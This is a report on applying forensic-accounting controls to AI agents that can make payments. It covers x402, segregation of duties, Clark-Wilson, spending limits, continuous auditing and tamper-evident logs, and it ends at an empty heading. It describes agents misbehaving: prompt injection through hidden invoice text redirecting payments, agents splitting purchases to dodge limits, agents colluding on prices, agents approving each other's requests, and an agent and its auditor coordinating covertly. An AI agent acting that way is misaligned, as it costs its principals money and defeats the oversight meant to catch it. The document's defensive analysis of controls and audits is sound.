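# Monitoring AI agents with payment authority using forensic accounting methods

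## AI agents that can pay, and the accounting methods proposed to watch them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps by calling other software. It has payment authority when it can commit or move money without a person confirming each payment. The person or organisation whose money it spends is its principal, and the supplier or paid service on the other side of the transaction is the counterparty. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws the boundary at the capacity to initiate or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. The program's sophistication matters little under this definition, which excludes a fluent customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation but may include a crude script with a wallet. In either case, the legal principal remains a human or an institution.

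Organisations have always had to let other people handle their money, and accountants have developed methods for catching those who misuse it. They divide the steps of a payment among several people, compare invoices with orders and deliveries, run automated tests on every transaction, and look for unusual patterns in the ledger. These methods developed around human employees and suppliers, who fear dismissal or prosecution and often need an accomplice to get past a colleague. Whether they still work when the payer is software depends first on how agents pay and how the money gets lost.

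### From request to settlement

For example, a company orders machine parts, and the supplier delivers them and emails an invoice for £800. An accounts-payable agent reads the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details. It then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, a check called the three-way match. If all three agree and the amount is under the agent's spending limit, the agent instructs a bank or payment platform to send the money, records the payment and marks the invoice as paid. This may happen weeks after the order. Unless the agent also placed the order, every document it relied on came from a buyer, a warehouse or the supplier.

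An agent that needs one credit record from a paid online database may pay through x402, an open protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase published in 2025. The agent requests the record, and the server replies with the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required", a price and an address to pay. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency (in practice USDC, pegged to the dollar), and resends its request with the signature attached. A third party called a facilitator verifies the signature and settles the transfer on a blockchain, and the server returns the record. Settlement takes about a second according to x402's *FAQ*, which gives a tenth of a cent per request as an example price.

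That exchange has no purchase order and no warehouse, and the agent pays before it sees what it bought. Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test of fraud detectors for agents that spend money, that this order of events makes one warning sign useless. In a checkout where the buyer authorises payment first and the money moves later, a seller who insists on taking the money before delivery looks suspicious. On x402 every honest seller does this, so it doesn't help distinguish fraudulent sellers from honest ones.

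*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agent registries, explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer of its type, so an outside observer cannot confidently identify agents' payments from the public ledger. According to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, the base protocol defines three messages but no sequence of payment states. An auditor working from stored receipts therefore cannot establish whether a refund followed a settled payment.

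### Which payments can be reversed

Card networks let agents pay with a token, a substitute number that stands in for the card's own. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa's arrangement with OpenAI ties each token to one agent. The user sets spending caps, restricts the merchants and decides which purchases need approval, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A card purchase happens in stages. The bank first authorises the amount, the merchant captures it later, and a refund or dispute can return the money after that, so a monitor that raises an alert the next day may still prevent a loss.

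Bank transfers are hard to reverse. The law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes how agents can start them directly through open banking, which lets outside software act on a bank account with the customer's permission. A transfer is a push payment, meaning that the payer's bank sends the money and, once it has arrived, generally has to ask for it back. By then a fraudster will have moved it, so what the payer recovers depends mostly on reimbursement rules.

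The basic x402 scheme, "exact", is also a push payment, but no institution handles refund requests, and a refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. Two further schemes let the buyer authorise a maximum and pay for actual use, or deposit a sum once and sign a voucher per request. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) observe in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that none of the three includes a hold that lapses when the seller fails to deliver. They work for a vendor, XDC AI, and propose their own remedy, but the gap follows from the protocol's design. Some extensions add an escrow to x402. Without escrow, a control has to either act before the agent signs or limit the possible loss in advance. Freshfields, for example, describes pre-funded "AI wallets" from which the agent can spend freely up to a capped budget.

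### How far agents pay in late 2026

Few consumers have given AI agents payment authority. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that people were shopping with AI but not yet handing agents control of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its US Pro subscribers, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises a security check on every purchase. An agent using it therefore has no payment authority in the sense defined above. That may change, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that the per-purchase check will not and should not last, because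 an agent that needs it is only "a faster checkout button".

Companies have gone somewhat further, mostly in pilots. Several of these test "know your agent" procedures, which establish whose agent is acting and what it may do, much as banks check the identity of their customers. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two. In a live pilot by Visa and the payment platforms BILL and Billtrust, an agent initiates payment of an invoice that the buyer has already approved, Billtrust authenticates the agent through a Visa protocol, and BILL completes the payment. In the other pilot, an agent from the Korean card issuer Hyundai Card managed the euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. It was monitored by another AI agent, from J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, which checked its identity, compared each request with a digitally signed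 mandate, and could then execute the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it.

Daly considers both pilots far from agents that choose vendors, negotiate and pay on their own. A transaction in China in July came closer. An agent built by the payments company Lianlian compared suppliers, ordered a product sample and paid for it within preset limits, according to finews.asia's *Visa and Lianlian Take Agentic AI Into B2B Payments*. This single order shows that the workflow can run from end to end, but not much more.

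Payment authority in the full sense is most common on x402. Spark's *x402* reports that Coinbase had counted 165 million transactions worth roughly $50 million and 69,000 active agents by April 2026, or about 30 cents per transaction and $700 per agent. The best-documented traffic is a much smaller set of 1,068 settlements in production records, for which Srivastava and Paul, of the company Gordon AI, measured a median payment of $0.007. Only six agents made those payments, and one made 81.6% of them, so the median largely reflects a single customer.

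### Who bears a loss

US law has no way to hold an AI agent responsible for its mistakes, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes, so a person or a firm has to bear the loss. Visa has said that it will handle disputes over agents' purchases under essentially its ordinary rules, Fortune (2026) reported. Those rules help when a merchant fails to deliver, but Wagman gives a harder example. A user asks for a family holiday within $5,000, and the agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and each merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman finds no rule that decides whether the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company should bear the loss.

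RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a London security think tank, applies two routes to a refund under British law to a hypothetical case. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, a technique known as prompt injection, and the agent pays. The first route requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, but a payer can consent in advance, and a bank can argue that this owner did. The second covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. The sending and receiving payment firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000. The definition of this fraud refers to deceiving a consumer, and doesn't settle whether deceiving only the consumer's software counts. Freshfields suggests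 that regulators might extend the scheme to agents by analogy, but they haven't yet done so.

Whoever decides such a dispute will need evidence of what the principal wanted, but payment records contain little of it. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, notes that the agent's own log may be the only record of the terms displayed when it agreed to buy. This is a problem for auditors, who normally want a record from someone other than the party they are examining.

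Signed mandates are a partial safeguard. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, the user signs a statement of the goal and the spending cap, and further signed records cover the agent's selection and the charge. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes a wallet that blocks any payment outside such a mandate, but acknowledges that an agent could still act badly within it.

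### Four sources of loss

Srivastava and Paul sort losses by whether the money goes to the counterparty, the principal, an outsider, or nobody in particular. Sorting them by what went wrong on the paying side is more useful for choosing controls, and gives four categories.

An outsider may deceive the agent, as in the invoice with hidden text. The agent then does its job using false information, which usually conflicts with something the principal already holds, such as the vendor master file, the organisation's record of approved suppliers and their bank details. A control that checks that record, and that the fraudster cannot write to, has a good chance of detecting the deception.

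A genuine counterparty may overcharge. Srivastava and Paul describe a seller that has the correct web domain and payment address and delivers a real service, but charges 30% above its own listed price. Know-your-agent checks would not catch this because they concern the buyer's agent, and the seller would pass identity checks because it is genuine. Only a record of what the price should have been will expose the overcharge, though honest sellers also change their prices.

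Agents can also make duplicate payments by mistake, without anyone intending to profit. When a settlement fails, an agent will often retry, and it can pay twice unless the retry carries the same identifier as the first attempt. In the traffic that Srivastava and Paul generated from production figures, 20.3% of settlements failed, 70% of the failures led to a retry, and 65% of the retries paid twice, which is about nine double payments for every hundred settlements. If the real rate is anywhere near that, operators would do well to check for duplicates before looking for fraud.

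Finally, an agent may pursue something its principal did not want. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that is told to find the lowest price and agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum they will all pay suppliers. Its payments would match their invoices and might even look like savings, but the agreement would create a legal problem for the principal. Accounting methods fit this case least well because the evidence is in messages between agents and hardly at all in the ledger.

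There is no sharp line between an agent making an error and an agent pursuing its task in an unwanted way. An agent that books the wrong weekend has probably made a mistake, but one that splits a purchase into three to stay under a limit may be finishing its task in the most direct way it found. Splitting the purchase would be evidence of intent in a human clerk, but it is much less clear what it indicates in an agent.

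### What forensic accounting is

Forensic accountants examine financial records to establish whether someone has taken or misused money, how they did it and how much was involved, with evidence strong enough to use in a dispute or in court. They originally did this work after a suspicion arose, but many of their tests now run routinely, before or soon after payment.

In a yearly financial audit, an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole present a fair picture. The auditor works largely from samples and sets aside errors too small to change a reader's view of the company. A million payments at the median Srivastava and Paul measured total $7,000, so a seller could overcharge a sizeable firm on every one of them and the auditor would still consider the error too small to matter.

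Card-fraud screening is closer in speed. It scores each payment as it happens and draws much of its strength from histories gathered across many merchants. But much of its work is spotting strangers who use somebody else's card, and an agent normally uses the credential its principal gave it. Screening can also flag legitimate payments. Freshfields notes that a burst of payment requests typically suggests a compromised account, but an agent can legitimately produce one in seconds. An executive at the payments firm FinteqHub told Daly that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server is also routine for an agent.

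### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments in a month, and 20 are improper. A monitor, meaning anything that checks a payment and returns a verdict or a score, flags 63 of the 1,000 payments for review. Of those 63, 14 are improper and 49 are legitimate.

Recall is the share of improper payments that the monitor flags (14 of 20, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (14 of 63, or 22%). Even with a false positive rate of 5%, nearly four in five alerts here are false, and that proportion rises as fraud gets rarer. The operator's review budget is the false positive rate it will accept.

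Recall means little on its own, since a monitor that flags every payment scores 100%. It is also the hardest of the three to measure. An operator can calculate precision by reviewing all 63 alerts, but those alerts don't include the six improper payments the monitor missed. To count them, someone has to plant the improper payments in advance or review every payment the monitor let through.

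## Segregation of duties, record matching and spending limits

Preventive controls act before the money leaves, so they can protect even irreversible payments. Most are older than computers and allow a payment only if several people cooperate or several documents match.

### One invoice and the people who handle it

In a company without agents, the purchase behind the earlier £800 invoice for machine parts involves several people. A production manager requests the parts. A purchasing officer approves the request and sends the supplier a purchase order. A warehouse clerk counts what arrives and records the quantity. An accounts-payable clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse record, then prepares the payment for a supervisor to approve. Someone in treasury releases the money. A bookkeeper who cannot release money records the payment and later checks the ledger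 against the bank statement. Small firms combine some of these jobs, but under segregation of duties no one person can request, approve, pay for and record the same purchase.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a payment process in which one clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, so a fraud needs two clerks and a supervisor. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may never do both for the same voucher. This is dynamic separation, because what a clerk may do depends on what that clerk has already done. Sandhu's mechanism keeps each voucher's history in the voucher's own record, and the system rejects a clerk who tries to issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared.

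Segregation of duties relies on a clerk and his supervisor having separate interests. To steal, the clerk has to ask the supervisor to join him, and the supervisor may refuse and report him. Neither has to be especially honest, as long as asking is risky. An AI agent has no job or liberty to lose, and its operator can't count on the prospect of shutdown or retraining to deter it the way prosecution deters a clerk. The people who run the agent can still be punished, but they may not know what it is doing.

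Companies can also lose segregation of duties without collusion. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments gives one identity the duties that decades of controls had kept separate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. Detection is delayed because the audit log shows what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent.

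That case also undermines the assumption of a stable identity, that the name on an approval belongs to one known party. Employees do share passwords, but agents identify themselves with secret keys, and an organisation may issue the same key to several agents. Anyone who copies that key can act as any of them. Segregating duties among agents therefore requires at least a separate key for each role.

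### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark and David Wilson published the best-known formal model of separated duties in 1987, in a paper comparing commercial and military computer security. Military systems mainly protected secrets, while businesses mainly need accurate records. In the Clark-Wilson model, important records, such as purchase orders and ledger balances, are "constrained data items". Only certified programs called "transformation procedures" may change them, and each must take the records from one valid state to another. Separate "integrity verification procedures" test whether the records are valid, for example by comparing the ledger with the bank statement.

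The system stores permissions as triples of a user, a procedure and the records that this user may change with it. For the machine parts, one triple would let the purchasing officer run "approve order" on purchase orders, and another would let the treasury clerk run "release payment" on approved payments and the bank ledger. Under the system's nine rules, among other things, somebody must certify that the list of triples keeps duties separate, the system must authenticate every user, and every procedure must write enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. A person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

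One of the rules is very hard for a language model to meet. It requires any procedure that reads an "unconstrained data item", such as an emailed invoice, to either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever it contains. A certifier can reasonably try to verify this for a short program that reads a fixed form, but not for a language model that reads free text, because prompt injection relies on inputs that the model mishandles.

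The model can still accommodate an agent as a user if the agent only proposes payments and a conventional program checks and executes them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on operating-system commands. When Jing only instructed three language models to require approval before dangerous actions, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Moving the decision to a gate outside the language model, with a separate executor and a sandbox, cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Much of the protection came from the sandbox, without which 30.8% of attacks succeeded. A payment system would have no exact equivalent of the sandbox, so these rates are a poor guide to payments, but instructions alone would probably fail there too.

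Jing also found a defect in an early version, which approved only a description of the action. An attacker could obtain approval and then swap the file before it ran. The equivalent in accounts payable is approving "£800 to the parts supplier" and letting the agent fill in the account number afterwards. An approval should cover the exact amount, account and invoice, and should work only once. Single use would also stop many of the double payments that agents make when they retry.

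Practitioners found the original model too rigid for offices. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duties but did not satisfy the Clark-Wilson rules. Sandhu wanted flexible roles because clerks go to lunch, take holidays and strike, and a supervisor has to stand in for them. Agents have no such absences, so a company can give each one a single permanent role, which makes the rigid model more suitable for them than for office staff.

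### Matching the documents and checking the bank details

Suppose the purchase order was for 40 bearings at £20 each. The warehouse recorded receiving 40 and the invoice is for £800, so the three-way match succeeds. If only 35 had arrived, the invoice would exceed the value of the delivery by £100 and the clerk would hold it. Companies usually tolerate small differences, perhaps 2%, so that rounding and freight charges don't stop every payment, but a supplier who learns the tolerance can overcharge within it.

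The match assumes almost nothing about the payer. It doesn't depend on the payer being afraid or slow, and it gives the same result whether a clerk or a program performs it. But it assumes that the three documents come from parties who would have to conspire to falsify them together. If an agent marks goods as received because the supplier emailed that they had arrived, the supplier has in effect written both the invoice and the goods receipt. For a purchase of data over x402, the buyer would have to create a substitute for the goods receipt by storing the quoted price and having software outside the seller's control check that the response contained what the agent ordered.

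A language model is useful for extracting figures from a badly scanned invoice, but an ordinary program should compare them. The person who approves the result needs more than the agent's summary. COSO publishes an internal-control framework that many companies use. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) treats a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output as relying on the AI, and the company must then hold the AI to the evidence standards of any other financial control. It does not treat a control owner who repeats the match on all items, or on a sample, as relying on the AI. The approval adds a separate opinion about the payment only if the approver repeats the match.

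None of the three documents reliably shows which account should be paid. A fraudster who knows about the bearings can send an invoice for the right amount with a different account number, and it will pass the match. Companies guard against this by paying only into accounts listed in the vendor master file and letting only staff who neither approve nor release payments change that file. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, an employee phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived, and a colleague approves the change.

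If the agent cannot edit the file, the payment program will use the old account even when the agent has been deceived by a fake invoice. The fraudster may then email a fake request to change the account. If one agent reads the request, looks up the phone number and records that the confirmation call took place, a single injected message could corrupt all three steps. A person or a separate system should make the call, because it protects against fraud only if it uses a channel the requester doesn't control.

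### Limits on amounts and speed

An approval limit lets a clerk pay up to, say, £1,000 alone and sends larger sums to a manager. This saves the manager's time for payments that could do real damage, but it also relies on the clerk being slow. A clerk who processes 60 invoices a day can misdirect at most £60,000 a day, and colleagues have some chance of noticing. An agent that makes one payment a second could misdirect the same amount in a minute. A limit on each payment therefore hardly restricts the total loss from an agent, so the operator also needs caps on the agent's spending per hour, per day and per counterparty.

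Fear of dismissal also discourages clerks from structuring (splitting a payment to stay under a limit), but it doesn't restrain an agent. Adding up payments by supplier and order catches structuring without having to establish a motive. The total has to include payments by all of the principal's agents, because three of them could each pay £800 of a £2,400 order.

Spending limits are also effective only if changes to them are controlled, and human fraud cases often involve overriding existing controls. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its outputs. In its example of an agent that posts reconciliations automatically, any change to the confidence threshold for posting requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a later check of a sample.

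Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes writing limits of this kind in a file that software can check and auditors can compare between versions. One example governs an agent that starts payments at a retail bank through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system. Its main rules are these:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | All of: customer identity check passed; risk score below 0.70; device trust at least 0.5; no sanctions match; amount at most 2,000; payee not new |
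| Escalate to a person | Any of: risk score 0.70 or more; new payee and amount of 1,000 or more; device trust below 0.5; location mismatch; payee screening score from 0.6 to just under 0.8 |
| Deny | Any of: identity check not passed; sanctions match; account flagged as a "mule" for moving stolen money; tamper check failed |

Suppose the company's £800 payment goes to a supplier it has paid before, with a risk score of 0.2, a device trust of 0.9 and no other suspicious signs. The payment meets every condition for "allow", so the agent pays it. If the risk score were 0.75, the decision would go to a person.

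Now suppose a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details and the risk score stays low. If the bank's software identifies payees by account number, this payee is new, so the "allow" rule no longer applies. But £800 is below the threshold for escalating new payees, and nothing triggers a denial, so the payment matches none of the three rules and the outcome depends on the system's default. If the software identifies payees by name instead, it still treats the payee as a familiar supplier, and the money goes to the fraudster.

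The printed rules also don't cover a payment of £2,500 to a known payee. Mavračić prints only selected rules, so the full card may cover both cases, but refusing or escalating any payment that no rule covers would be a safer default. Some payments match two rules. For example, a payment to a familiar payee with a location mismatch qualifies for both "allow" and "escalate", so the system also needs an order of precedence, presumably one in which the stricter rule applies.

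The card addresses speed with a detector for more than three payments in an hour. If that detector blocked payments, an agent could send at most £6,000 an hour without review. However, none of the three rules includes the count, and Mavračić describes the detectors as running asynchronously, so a fast agent could send much more before anyone responded. Mavračić envisages both external gateways that apply the card and agents that read and enforce their own. Jing's results support using the gateway, at least for irreversible payments.

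### Whether two agents count as two parties

A company that automates all of accounts payable might try to segregate duties by having one agent prepare payments and another approve them. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other, which a human cannot do. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an experiment with AI-run shops, a manager agent overseeing a shopkeeping agent approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused it.

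In 1990, when companies had begun to let programs make approval decisions, Sandhu argued that separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a payment, and that no programmer should be able to modify all three. Some had argued that a single program could do all three steps, provided that its programmer didn't also operate it. By Sandhu's standard, two agents built on one model are close to being one party, since the same developer trained both. They are closer still if one team writes the instructions for both.

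In practice, the approving agent can miss the same errors as the preparing agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset. Errors were more alike when models shared a provider or base architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Buying the second agent from another vendor therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors.

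The size of the problem is harder to estimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The measure itself produces part of the correlation, because every model's error is its distance from the same outcome. Two unrelated forecasters who answered 50% to every question would show a perfect correlation. These results also come from exam-style questions and forecasts, and an approver who checks an invoice against a vendor file has an easier task with clearer evidence.

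Two copies of one model will still catch some of each other's mistakes. When Jing repeated identical cases with the models' randomness set to its minimum, the runs agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, so a second copy may well correctly read a digit that the first misread. But it is much less likely to resist an injected instruction that works on the whole model family, which is when an approver matters most. For segregation of duties in the accountant's sense, at least one party should be a person or a conventional program, with its own access to the original records.

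### What rotation and leave could mean for software

The *Handbook of Information Security Management* says that organisations rotate jobs to make it harder for employees to collaborate in taking complete control of a transaction. A purchasing officer and a supplier need time to trust each other enough to collude, and replacing the officer ends the arrangement. Mandatory leave makes fraud harder to conceal. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two uninterrupted weeks off a year while a colleague does their work. A clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers it with the next customer's has to keep doing so, and a substitute who opens the post tends to discover the scheme.

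An agent takes no leave, and restarting it achieves little if the new copy has the same model, instructions and memory. To get the benefit of rotation, the company needs a substitute that does the same work without the usual agent's history. It could, for instance, send two weeks of invoices each quarter through another vendor's model or a rule-based program, with no access to the usual agent's notes, and investigate every payment on which the two differ. A supplier who had learned which wording gets a doubtful invoice past the usual agent would then have to work out what gets past the substitute. This proposal rests on an analogy with human practice, so it is unclear how much fraud it would expose, and the substitute would make its own mistakes.

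Some companies may already be rotating their agents without knowing it. COSO warns that a vendor's update can change how a model performs, so an agent may behave differently from one month to the next. An employee's habits rarely change overnight, and a reviewer who knows them can notice when something is off. An agent's payment record needs to include the model version and the instructions in force, or an investigator cannot tell which version of the agent made the payment.

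### A procurement agent audited in three ways

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) combine several of these problems in one hypothetical case, in which an agent reads purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts, performs the three-way match and flags exceptions. They analyze what each type of audit could detect by design, but they ran no experiment on the case, and the percentages they calculate later depend on parameters they chose.

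Under one scheme, an audit receives three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, how few components the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. In configuration A, the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions, and the audit scores 0 on all three criteria. In configuration B, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the record matching from the provider's logs. In configuration C, an outside firm repeats the matching with a different vendor's model and a deterministic rule engine. The original agent also runs on hardware that can prove which code it executed, and it signs its actions into a log that outsiders witness.

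The authors then consider four faults:

| Fault | A: the agent reports on itself | B: internal audit, same model family | C: outside audit, different model and rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a supplier's note suppresses an exception | Cannot catch | May catch, but tends to miss what the agent missed | May catch, almost independently of the agent |
| Duplicate invoice with altered payee details | May catch | May catch, but tends to miss what the agent missed | Must catch |
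| An operator rewrites the exception log afterwards | Cannot catch | Cannot catch | Must catch |
| Agent and auditor secretly coordinate | Does not arise | Cannot catch | Must catch |

A conscientious company might well set up Configuration B, which receives the same overall grade as A because its agent and auditor share a model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that B is no better than self-reporting. That seems too harsh, since their own table gives B some chance of finding the suppressed exception and A none. Their conclusion is better supported in the case of the rewritten log, because even an excellent auditor would find nothing wrong in it.

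Two of the entries under C overstate what the design can do. The "must catch" entry for secret coordination means only that the agent and auditor share no vendor or tools through which to coordinate, and the paper accepts that hidden channels could remain. The claim about duplicate invoices is sounder, because a rule engine can detect that the company has already paid for the order. But if the invoice with the altered payee arrives before the genuine one, there is no duplicate to find and the match succeeds. As the paper notes, such programs check only what someone has programmed them to check, so the engine will catch this fraud only if it also compares the account with the vendor master file, and only if the fraudster hasn't already changed that file.

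All three configurations examine payments that the agent has already processed, so even if they are certain to catch an improper payment, they may catch it too late to recover the money. The rule engine could run before payment instead, because it needs only the orders, receipts, vendor file and list of paid invoices, which the company already has by then.

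## Continuous auditing and anomaly tests

Preventive controls mostly check payments one at a time, but some losses, such as those from a slow rise in one seller's prices, are visible only across many payments. Continuous auditing tests every transaction as it happens or soon afterwards to find such patterns, whereas an ordinary audit tests a sample months later.

### From audit modules to the AT&T system

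*Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published in 1989) describes an early method, the embedded audit module, which is code inside an application that captures information for auditors while the application runs. A module in a payment program might copy every payment to a new supplier into a separate file. But because the module is part of the program it monitors, anyone who can alter the program can probably switch the module off.

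*The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; originally 1991) describes a system that AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed for the company's internal auditors, which moved the audit to a separate machine. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains its four steps. First, AT&T's computers sent the auditors' workstation a copy of the reports they already produced for managers, and software there extracted the figures. Second, the software compared the figures with fixed standards and with each other. Third, it raised an alarm if a figure was out of range. Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm: faults in the audit system itself, problems for operating managers, exceptions for the auditor, and crises for top management. Finally, the auditor followed up the exceptions.

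Many of the rules compared one stage of a process with the next. In Vasarhelyi's illustration, a telephone company receives records of long-distance calls on tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, and a call costs 71 cents before a 25% discount that 47% of customers get. Each tape should therefore produce about $35,400 in bills. If 40 tapes arrive and the bills come to $1.1 million instead of the expected $1.4 million, something has gone missing, even if every individual bill is correct.

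Vasarhelyi acknowledges that most organisations probably lacked the data to set sensible alarm thresholds, and that the project did very little to validate its built-in rules. Automation also removed the supervisor's "sniff test", the ability to notice something odd that no rule covered, and companies lose the same ability when they replace clerks with agents.

In *Know Your Enemy*, a 2026 conference talk, Vasudevan demonstrates a current version of the process on invented data. An ordinary program applies the rules, an AI agent collects evidence about an alert from four sources, and an auditor decides what to do. Vasudevan says the agent does its part in 30 to 60 seconds, while a person would take 30 to 60 minutes. Even that is too slow to stop an irreversible payment, so the system should also be able to suspend the paying agent's credentials before its next payment.

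### Keeping the log outside the agent

All these tests depend on a record of what the agent did. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. An attacker who has tricked an agent into paying could then use the same access to remove the evidence. The log should therefore be stored where the agent can't write to it, and a separate program, such as the gateway that sends the payments, should make the entries.

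A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, gives each row of its log a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, computed from the sequence number, the previous hash and the row's contents. Suppose row 41 records a payment of £800 to a parts supplier and its hash starts with 7c1e. Row 42 also contains that hash. If somebody changes the £800 to £80, the hash of row 41 no longer matches its contents, and a program that recomputes the chain from the beginning will report a break at row 41.

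If the forger controls the whole table, they could also recompute the hash of row 41 and every row after it, which would produce a valid chain. The change can be detected only if another party holds a copy of the latest hash from before it was made. For example, an operator might send the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

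A hash chain also can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity, because no field in a log can reveal an event that was never logged.

Zhao's remedy is to reconcile the log in both directions with a record that the agent doesn't write and that necessarily includes every action. Payments suit this unusually well because a bank statement lists every transfer from an account and a blockchain lists every transfer from a wallet. Each log entry should match a transfer, and every transfer should appear in the log. The comparison will still miss transfers from any account or wallet that the auditor doesn't know about.

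Suppose the company claims that a person approved every payment in March. Under Zhao's rules, one genuine payment without an approval contradicts this claim if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs an approval for every payment and evidence that no payment is missing. If a server failure destroyed an hour of approvals, the claim may be undecidable. In Zhao's worked case, an entry in the agent's log recording that the user clicked "confirm" doesn't count as an approval, because the approval has to exist in the separate system that issues it.

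Entries can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web addresses in which 74 of the stored readings stopped at exactly the recorder's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the first part of the content. A log that keeps only the first page of each invoice would have the same defect, and a hash chain would not reveal it.

### Duplicate payments

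Each anomaly test run on these records flags some legitimate payments, and the total grows as tests are added. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of legitimate traffic, together sent 47% of it for review. An operator therefore has to set its review budget for the tests as a group.

In one of Vasudevan's examples, a company pays a staffing firm $14,200 for invoice INV-2026-0412. Twelve days later, the firm submits the same invoice number for $14,500. A test that matches supplier, invoice number and amount misses the duplicate, but one that matches only supplier and invoice number catches it. The test can't show whether the firm made a clerical error or hoped to be paid twice, but the company should hold the second payment in either case.

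The test for duplicate payments needs an identifier that links two payments for the same thing. Invoices have one, so the test works for an accounts-payable agent. On x402, an agent that buys two records for $0.007 each can leave the same trace as an agent that pays twice for one record, with the same service, amount and timing. Srivastava and Paul found that only a "request fingerprint", one per intended purchase, separates the two cases. If the agent's software creates the fingerprint before the first attempt and keeps it through every retry, auditors can find duplicates simply by comparing fingerprints. This is more reliable than comparing invoice numbers, which people mistype.

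### Payments just below a limit

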